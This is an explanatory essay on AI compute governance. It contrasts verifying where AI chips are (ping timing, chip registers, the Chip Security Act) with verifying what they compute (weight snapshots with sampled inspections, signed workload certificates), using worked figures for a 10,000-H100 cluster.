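# Knowing where AI chips are versus knowing what they compute

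## Two questions about a chip: where it is and what it computes

An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies and states use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. During training, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Many proposals for regulating AI start from the chips because, unlike software and data, they can't be copied. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

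Such proposals involve an operator (called the "prover" in technical papers), which is the company or state whose chips are being checked, and a verifier, which may be a regulator, a foreign state or an international body. The verifier can ask the operator where the chips are and what they have been computing. Location verification checks that each chip is where its owner declared it to be, for example by timing signals between the chip and servers at known places. Workload verification checks that the operator used the chips for the workloads, or computing jobs, it declared and for no other large ones.

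Suppose the owner of a cluster of 10,000 H100s has registered it by declaring its ownership and location to the verifier. The cluster draws about 10 megawatts of power and is a small part of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts at 20.2 million. The operator could spend a month using the cluster to serve a chatbot, simulate weather, or train a model that a treaty forbids. In all three cases, the location record would show 10,000 chips that stayed at one address.

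The cluster could easily carry out the forbidden run. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 of these a second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. Ten thousand chips at that rate perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^25 in a month.

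### Rules on possession, on conduct and on the resulting model

How much the identical record matters depends on what the rule forbids.

Export controls restrict who may hold AI chips and in which countries. The Chip Security Act is one such measure, which the US Congress was negotiating in November 2026 as part of its annual defence bill. It would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can establish whether someone has "illegally diverted" them to "destinations of concern", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Enforcing such a rule depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are. However, a firm in a barred country can rent time on a chip that never leaves its permitted address, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting capacity in other jurisdictions as a way around any measure that depends on geolocation. A location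 record can therefore support a ban on holding chips, but it is poor evidence of who has used them remotely.

Rules on conduct restrict what operators do with chips but leave the chips where they are. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The example cluster would cross the upper limit in about three days. In twelve days, it could match the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

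A location record is useful for checking a rule of this kind because it puts a ceiling on how much computation a site can have done. A hundred H100s at the same pace would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and ten would need nearly eight years. If a verifier knows that a site holds ten chips and has no link to any other site, it needn't worry about that site. At 10,000 chips, the ceiling for one month is ten times the limit, so the record can't show whether the site complied. Knowing that the operator bought the chips for inference doesn't help much either, because most chips that run AI models can also train them, as the *Summary* of methods for verifying AI treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, points out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accordingly describes two steps for such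 a treaty. The parties first locate and monitor a large share of the world's AI chips, then check that those chips do only permitted work, such as inference on existing models.

A rule can also apply to the model that training produces. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check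 compliance or what would follow from a breach.

Even if somebody filled those gaps, the verifier would still have to test the model itself, since two runs of equal size can produce models of unequal ability if one developer has better data or algorithms. It would also have to make sure that the operator had not submitted a weaker model for testing than the one it uses, a problem MIRI discusses along with possible defences. According to MIRI, AI capabilities are also outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them. Knowing where the chips are adds almost nothing here because, as before, it shows only which buildings could have produced a powerful model.

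### Checking records that the operator wants to keep secret

An operator could answer any question about its chips by handing over its code, data and models. Operators will not do this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that companies fear competitors will learn what gives them their advantage, and states fear other states will find weaknesses in their military or industrial systems.

Operators have to reveal much less to show where their chips are than to show what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND think tank, compares declarations of ownership with declarations of use. A full declaration of use would contain model weights and algorithms, which are worth stealing. A declaration of ownership contains facts about data centres, which are much less useful to a competitor. An enemy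 might use those facts to pick military targets, but Baker and colleagues observe that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more wary, warning that location and computing capacity can themselves reveal strategic information. Even so, the difference in what operators must reveal helps explain why location is easier to ask for.

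Proposals for checking use try to work despite the secrecy by relying on hashes, digital signatures and tamper evidence, which are all standard tools. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, but the string does not reveal the file. An operator can give the verifier a hash of its records now and produce the records later, inside a secure facility, where the verifier can confirm that they are the same records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes doing this for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. A digital signature is a code attached to a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. If each chip holds its own key, a signed message identifies the chip that sent it. A device is tamper-evident, a weaker property than tamper-proof,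 if nobody can open or alter it without leaving traces that an inspector would find.

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the operator committed to it, but a false record can also have a matching hash. A signature shows which key signed a message, so it identifies the chip only if nobody has extracted the key. A verifier who wants to know what 10,000 chips did last month also needs evidence that the record was true and complete when the operator made it.

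### The four verification tasks

Baker and colleagues turned that need into a list by adapting the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. In their version, the operator declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it used them for, and the verifier then has four things to establish. The list below pairs each one with the breach that the example operator could commit if the verifier neglected it. The labels in brackets come from the technical literature.

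1. The operator reports its declared uses truthfully (1.A). Otherwise it could declare a month of weather simulation and train a model instead.
2. The declared uses obey the rule (1.B). Otherwise it could openly declare a run of 10^25 FLOP and hope that nobody compared the figure with the limit.
3. The registered chips have no large undeclared use (2.A). Otherwise it could truthfully declare a chatbot that occupies 9,000 of the chips and leave out the other 1,000, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.
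4. No large undeclared clusters exist (2.B). Otherwise it could give a true and complete account of this cluster and train the forbidden model in another building.

Together, these four are enough to establish that every large use of AI chips obeys the rule. Any such use takes place on either a registered cluster or an unregistered one. If no large unregistered clusters exist, it takes place on a registered one. If registered clusters have no large undeclared uses, the operator has declared it. If declarations are truthful, the declaration describes what really happened, and if the declared use obeys the rule, so does the actual use. The argument covers even large uses the verifier never thought to look for, so it suits a prohibition, where the operator has to show that something did *not* happen. All four are also necessary, as the breaches in the list show.

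The logic is sound, but a real verifier will never be certain of its premises. If it is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, and its doubts are independent, it is only about 81 percent sure that all four hold. An operator bent on cheating would also concentrate on whichever task the verifier performs worst.

Looking only for large undeclared workloads and large hidden clusters leaves a subtler gap. An operator might combine a modest amount of undeclared work on its registered chips with a modest hidden cluster elsewhere, and the combined run could break the limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an operator adds older, unregistered hardware to a run on newer, tracked chips. Baker and colleagues' remedy is to leave a margin by setting the threshold for each part at, say, half the threshold for the whole.

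The level of the threshold matters more than the margin. Baker and colleagues count a use as large if it occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, a scale they chose partly so that verification would not intrude on small clusters and consumer hardware. At the pace assumed above, 2,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, which is four times the limit in the 2025 draft treaty. So a verifier could complete all four tasks at the scale Baker and colleagues chose and still miss a run that the treaty bans. Enforcing the lower limit would require finer measurements than they set out to describe.

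Some rules require only some of the four tasks. To enforce a cap on how much computing power anyone may own, Baker and colleagues note, a verifier can collect declarations of ownership and look for undeclared clusters, without checking how the chips are used. A ban on certain kinds of training requires more. The verifier must know how much chip time went into training and how much into everything else, and must then examine the training closely, though it need not confirm every detail of other uses, such as a chatbot or a weather simulation. A limit on what models can do, applied to models both in development and in use, requires all four tasks. Checking whether declared uses obey the rule is also far harder than under a limit on training size, because the verifier must measure an ability rather than just compare two numbers. Even a perfect check would not show whether a model under the limit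 is safe, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

Location tracking helps in the search for undeclared clusters. If registered chips stay at their declared addresses, nobody is moving them to a hidden site. This covers only chips that were registered, a limitation that is clearer in the rival scheme of Koopmanschap and Barten, which separates tracking newly made chips from detecting existing ones that are already out of sight. Their scheme also puts everything that might go wrong inside a monitored facility under a single heading, escape from control. That division is sensible for a treaty as a whole but too coarse for determining what known chips compute, because the heading includes false reports, honest reports of forbidden work and unreported work, which each require different evidence.

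Tracking also helps a little with the check for undeclared use, because the verifier can work out how many chip-hours the operator has to account for. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Knowing a cluster's address doesn't help the verifier judge whether the operator's reports are true or whether the reported work was allowed. Equipment that monitors what a cluster does, in turn, doesn't help find hidden clusters. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to help establish that declared uses are truthful and that registered chips have no undeclared uses, and they excluded hidden clusters from its scope.

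## What location tracking and chip registers establish

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a chip register, a list in which each entry might hold a chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it is in use. An operator can enter a false location, so a verifier needs a way to check the entries without relying on the operator's word.

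GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and IAPS notes that anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that locate a device by nearby phone masts or wifi routers rely on insecure public infrastructure and would usually need an antenna on the chip. The leading proposals instead measure how long a signal takes to travel.

### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based, or ping-based, location verification relies on landmarks, which are servers that the verifier trusts and whose locations are known. A check has four steps.

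1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. Because the number is new, the operator can't have prepared the reply in advance.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the time into a distance. Light covers about 200 km of glass fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 km.

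Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s has declared an address in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from one of the chips after 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 km of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so this single reply is enough to rule out China.

A circle with a 200 km radius around a landmark in Singapore covers the whole city-state, Johor and part of Indonesia, so it can't show which of the three a chip is in. The chip may be only 20 km away, because cable detours and equipment delays at both ends add to the signal's travel time. More landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

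IAPS puts the precision of such methods between about 10 km and 1,000 km. Much of that spread comes from how the verifier converts time into distance in step 4. The limit of 100 km per millisecond follows from physics, so over fibre any error makes the circle too large. (Radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km.) To get a smaller circle, the verifier can assume the slower signal speeds typical of the public internet. But an operator with a private line can beat those speeds, as IAPS warns, and a distant chip would then appear closer than it is.

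An operator can't make a chip seem closer by delaying its reply, because a delay only enlarges the circle where the chip could be. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), a deliberately slowed chip would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which regulators could treat as a sign of tampering.

None of this is expensive by industry standards. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS figure of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For comparison, AI Frontiers mentions a single deal to smuggle just over 8,000 AI chips to Russia that was worth $300 million.

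Precision matters more than cost, and the precision a verifier needs depends on the rule. To enforce an export control, it only has to show that a chip is not in a barred country. IAPS calls this the anti-smuggling problem and thinks chips should have a solution to it as soon as possible. A treaty that limits training requires more precision, because China's registered chips would legally be in China, and the verifier would want to know whether a given chip was in the declared building or in an undeclared one across the city. Putting a landmark inside the building doesn't fully solve this, because the time the chip takes to compute its signature then matters more than the signal's travel time, and half a millisecond of unexplained processing is equivalent to 50 km of distance.

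### Whether the right chip answered

The response time shows how far away the device that replied could be, but only the secret key identifies that device as the registered chip. If somebody copied the key to another device and left that device in Johor, the landmark would keep receiving prompt, valid replies after the chip was gone.

James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. This is a reasonable defence against a smuggler who has to process a shipment of chips quickly, but a weaker one against a state that owns the chips, because it has laboratories and can keep a chip for as long as it likes.

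*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes to address this weakness by identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint, meaning its measurable physical peculiarities, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough to impersonate it. In what the paper describes as small-scale tests, the proof of concept recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100 percent accuracy.

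That result shows that chips of this kind differ measurably, but it gives little evidence about whether a national register would work. Ten thousand chips form about 50 million pairs, so a method that confused only one pair in a million would confuse about 50 pairs in the example cluster alone. A register would also need fingerprints that stay recognisable through years of heat and wear. Until larger trials settle these points, a ping is good evidence of a chip's location when the adversary is an ordinary smuggler, but weaker evidence when it is a determined state.

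### Counting chips and following them from the factory

An inspector who reads serial numbers inside a data centre can confirm that the chips are in that building, which a ping can't do. The inspector's count applies only to the day of the visit, but pings can cover the weeks between visits.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining location pings with physical inspections. CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged these two the most feasible, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and schemes in which owners mail chips in for examination. Pings cost less than inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows, so CSET would use them for routine checks and send inspectors to follow up leads.

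Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act provides for "periodic" audits, a word that doesn't require random dates or short notice. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

A count can also confirm only chips that somebody registered. To know that the register is complete, the verifier has to follow chips from manufacture, where there are few makers and good records, through each later owner. This chain of custody tends to break at resale. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company, which is the last owner on record, then disappears.

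CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls), the chip designers or a trusted third party. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers can expose diversion during delivery, but they don't cover the years of use that follow.

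Any register started now will have gaps because many chips have already been smuggled. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. AI Frontiers gives a figure of about 100,000 for the same year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. The number is uncertain, but even the low end of that range is more than the 10,000 chips in the example cluster. Custody records from the factory onwards can stop the gap from growing, but they won't find chips that are already missing.

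### Where the policy stands in December 2026

Location checks are close to becoming American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the package's text could appear within days.

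The act requires less than the phrase "location tracking" suggests. In the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the security mechanism must be in place within a year of enactment; the original bill allowed 180 days. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms qualify. Pings are only one option, so the act could take full effect without anyone timing a signal. Other options are on-site audits and certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. CAIS Action Fund explains that these alternatives suit data centres with no connection to outside networks.

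It also leaves most of the information with companies. CAIS Action Fund describes a system in which companies receive the location data and notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may be enough to catch smugglers, but a treaty verifier would need the whole list, including the chips that never gave cause for suspicion. One clause of the act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that Congress should make the record compulsory, partly because a later treaty could build on it. She is right that the record would be valuable, though it would leave out every chip that stays in the United States.

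Nvidia has acted before the law required it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software infers whether chips are at their authorised sites from data that the servers report and from the delay in their communications. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. The arrangement also has Nvidia checking its own customers. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks and reporting servers to avoid such conflicts of interest.

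The announcement changed an eighteen-month argument about feasibility. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade bodies wrote to the House committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act who used to design chips, gave a different account in an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

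This is one politician's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass, but better evidence supports the same conclusion. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had already acknowledged in 2025 that it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location, and researchers had demonstrated the timing method on H100s. Nvidia now requires its customers to run such software, so it can hardly claim that the basic function is impossible. It is still unclear whether the method would withstand a capable adversary, and sceptics have reason to doubt it. CSET thinks location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but it also says their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

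Other objections concern trade and policy. Transformer describes the fear that foreign customers will distrust chips with an American tracking feature and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. CAIS Action Fund replies that verification would allow more exports, because without it the only defence against smuggling is to block sales to whole regions. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, prefers stricter vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and better monitoring of cloud services. Cloud monitoring is the most relevant of these proposals here because it deals with who is using the chips.

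### The ceiling on what a site can have computed

The one thing that an accurate register establishes about use is the ceiling on a site's computation, which is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves. For the example cluster, at the pace assumed earlier and over the 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days, the sum is

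10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

The register lists the number and type of chips, and the verifier can look up the peak speed for that type. It doesn't record utilisation, and a more skilful operator might exceed the assumed 40 percent. An H100 can also perform about twice as many operations per second at lower numerical precision, which some developers now use in training. To clear a site on the register alone, a verifier should therefore assume 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100 and full utilisation, which is five times the usual estimate.

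The difference matters most for mid-sized sites. The table shows how long a site would take under each assumption to reach 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in the 2025 draft treaty.

| H100s at the site | Time at a typical pace | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 14 hours |

The times in the right-hand column are shorter than any operator would achieve, so they hold however good its engineers are. Using them for a site with 100 chips cuts the period in which a verifier needn't worry from nine months to two. For a site with 10,000 chips, the choice of assumption hardly matters, because the site could break the limit many times over in a month.

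Ten H100s running at the typical pace could reach the draft treaty's lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in 29 days. A register can therefore clear a very small site of suspicion of a banned run, but it can't show whether the site carried out a smaller run that needed approval.

All these figures assume that the site is isolated. A verifier can't tell from an address which other sites a data centre exchanges data with, and ten linked sites of 100 chips each have the same ceiling as one site of 1,000. Unless the verifier has separate evidence about the links, it is safest to count all the chips one operator controls. Few large companies would then have a ceiling low enough to be useful.

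IAPS suggests a more ambitious use of location data. Regulators could look for large concentrations of active chips, which might be a sign of training, and roughly estimate the model's size. Its example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which set reporting requirements for clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A cluster of that size deserves attention, but its size only sets an upper limit on the model it could have trained. The chips might instead be answering customers' questions, or they might be idle, since a reply to a ping shows only that a chip has power and a connection.

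### Silence about workloads as a safeguard and as a gap

Supporters of the Chip Security Act see it as an advantage that location checks don't reveal what a chip computes. CAIS Action Fund says the act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute", in response to critics who compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read private messages. Software that times a reply has no access to models or data, and the act rules out any requirement for a kill switch that could disable a chip remotely. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the method would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip".

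CAIS Action Fund adds that chip operators already record the power use and temperature of every chip, and that patterns in power use could reveal when a company is training a model. A location reading accurate to about 50 miles is much less intrusive than these records.

An enforcer can apply a rule about possession without knowing what a chip computes, which location tracking and chip registers don't show. A chip in a barred country breaches the rule whether it is training a weapon-design model or sitting in its box, so learning about the workload would give the enforcer a company's secrets for no purpose.

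Export policy now covers the use of chips as well as their possession. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November also covered new Commerce Department rules on remote access, which deal with customers who use chips over a network without receiving them. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible diversion, shows why remote access matters. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) summarises internal documents, examined by Reuters, that record $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia equipment, some of them with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The documents don't prove that any chips reached China, and they don't identify everyone who used the computing capacity. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If every ping had placed its chips at the right address, investigators would know that the hardware had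 stayed put but would still have to find out who had been using it.

To enforce a rule about conduct, such as a cap on training, a verifier needs to know what chips compute, which the register doesn't record. More landmarks, better fingerprints and more frequent counts would make the register more accurate without adding that information. A government also couldn't quietly extend the system to cover workloads, because the system's supporters have promised companies and foreign buyers that it will never cover them. The technical foundation is easier to reuse than the political one. A chip that can sign a reply about its location could also sign a log of its activity, if somebody designs the log and operators agree to keep it.

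## Logs kept by the chip and inspection of a sample

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it is training, and that inspectors read the records of a small random sample of chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The paper also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to rely on these records. The design is meant for an operator that would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply.

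### Snapshots of the weights

The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions, does the logging.

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the server's ordinary processor, which saves them in the operator's own storage. This copy is a weight snapshot.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot. It either stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.
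4. Later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the operator for the snapshot that matches it.
5. The operator also supplies records of the training run that produced the snapshot, and the two sides check in a secure facility that the records and the snapshot agree.

Until the last step the verifier holds only hashes, and the operator's models stay in its own storage.

The snapshots have to happen at random moments because an operator who knew when the next one was due could swap harmless weights into memory just beforehand.

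The log from one chip can expose a whole training run. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the weights among many chips, which update their parts together after each step. Each part therefore depends on the settings of the whole run and on all the data so far. A different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same millions or billions of numbers in any part, so an operator that used 4,000 chips for a forbidden run would have to hide the logs of all 4,000.

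A snapshot alone, however, gives the verifier only a fragment of an unknown model, which could come from a small experiment or a large, forbidden run. The operator therefore has to keep records of every training run on the sampled chips. Shavit would treat a refusal to produce these records as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

### How many chips to inspect

Ideally, chips would transmit their logs remotely, without inspection visits. Shavit thinks remote reporting would deter most operators but not the most capable ones, because somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could see. The inspector therefore checks the chip's serial number against the register, reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. The inspection can take place at the data centre, or the operator can remove the storage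 drives and ship the servers to a neutral site.

Inspectors can check just a sample of chips, because one snapshot from the forbidden run, or one chip that somebody has tampered with, is enough evidence. For example, the operator that declared a chatbot on 9,000 of its 10,000 chips trained a model on the other 1,000 for a month. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those 1,000 will have logged at least one during the run. Inspecting one of the operator's chips at random then has about a 9.5 percent chance of finding evidence, and inspecting 24 raises the chance to 90 percent.

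Shavit's formula generalises this:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOP that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
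| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

One chip can perform aT operations during the run, so H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish it, and dividing by C gives their share of the operator's fleet. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in a monitoring period. Multiplying the share by this chance gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence, and the logarithms convert this to the number of inspections needed for an overall chance of p. The factor Tm/T lowers that number for runs that last several monitoring periods, because inspectors draw a new sample in each period.

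In the worked example, the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,819 chips for 30 days, which is 3.8 percent of the fleet. Since 95 percent of those chips will have logged a snapshot, each inspection has a 3.6 percent chance of finding one. The formula gives 62.3 inspections a month, or about 760 a year. Shavit's table lists 771, the result for the same run spread over a year on 314 chips. Both annual figures are less than 1 percent of the fleet. For an operator with ten million chips, the number grows proportionally to about 77,000.

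The two answers are close because an operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to include a chip from the run, but more inspections take place before the run ends. Shavit calculated that making a run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

The 90 percent figure applies only to runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped the run there. A verifier that wants to catch smaller excesses can halve H, which doubles the number of inspections. Shavit doubts that runs between H and 2H matter much, since models improve slowly with extra computation.

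The logging also reduces the operator's available computing time. The chips in a training run work in step, so when one freezes for a snapshot, the others may have to wait. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 10,000 chips would stop 1,000 times a day, or every 86 seconds. If each stop lasted one second, the operator would lose about 1.2 percent of its computing time, and a run on 100,000 chips would lose nearly 12 percent. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would cut the larger run's loss to about 1 percent but require nearly four times as many inspections.

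### The size of an inspectorate

Several operators could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, and a government could order its companies to do so. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one fleet, which takes far more inspections. The 2023 estimate is for ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would take 232 inspectors if each could examine 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

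Both the stock of chips and the largest training runs have grown since then. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the stock at 20.2 million frontier chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions clusters of more than 100,000 H100s. A training run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is probably low for a frontier run in late 2026, because the paper also reports that the computation in the largest runs had been growing more than fourfold a year.

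The table applies Shavit's formula to 20.2 million chips, treating each as an H100 and keeping the other assumptions of the worked case.

| Value of H | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (recent frontier run) | 5,000 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^24 FLOP (upper limit in the 2025 draft treaty) | 1.5 million | 1,540 |
| 10^22 FLOP (approval threshold in the same draft) | 154 million | 154,000 |

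Many chips in the stock are faster than an H100, and the number of inspections rises in proportion to their speed. The rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is also only Shavit's estimate.

A small agency could catch frontier runs even if these numbers are several times too low. Enforcing the draft treaty's upper limit would take more than five times as many inspectors as the atomic agency had, which is expensive but conceivable for an industry of this size. Sampling could not enforce the approval threshold, because inspectors would have to examine every chip in the world more than seven times a year. Sampling therefore works best for a rule about the largest runs, and a treaty with a low limit would need other methods as well.

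### Signed certificates for every job

A snapshot records part of a model at one instant. Baker and colleagues describe a fuller log of workload certificates, which are signed records of how each job produced its results. One certificate might confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data, and another that a particular model produced a particular answer.

The scheme depends on secure boot, a hardware feature that prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. The approved software would handle each job in four steps.

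1. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and data that are actually running. It can't assume that whatever leaves the cluster at the end is the trained model, because an operator could disguise the model as something harmless. It can look for typical patterns, such as the way chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights during training.
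3. It checks that the job obeys the rule, for example by running a safety test on the model.
4. It signs a certificate and adds one to a counter that the operator can't reset, so that the verifier will notice if a certificate is missing.

The second and third steps could use Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that isolates data even from the machine's owner and produces a signed statement of which program ran. The verifier could then test a secret model without seeing it or revealing the test questions to the operator.

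If all this worked, certificates would cover every verification task except the search for hidden clusters. A verifier wouldn't have to rely on catching a run by chance, as it does with snapshots. But the second step is still unsolved, because nobody has a reliable way to recognise weights and data that an operator has disguised.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes separate "guarantee processors" that would issue receipts for the data the AI chips processed, then combine them into a summary of, say, a whole training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers one such processor in a sealed enclosure easier to protect than security circuits spread across the chip. But if that processor failed, there would be no other safeguard. The published designs also don't address how much it would slow the AI chip.

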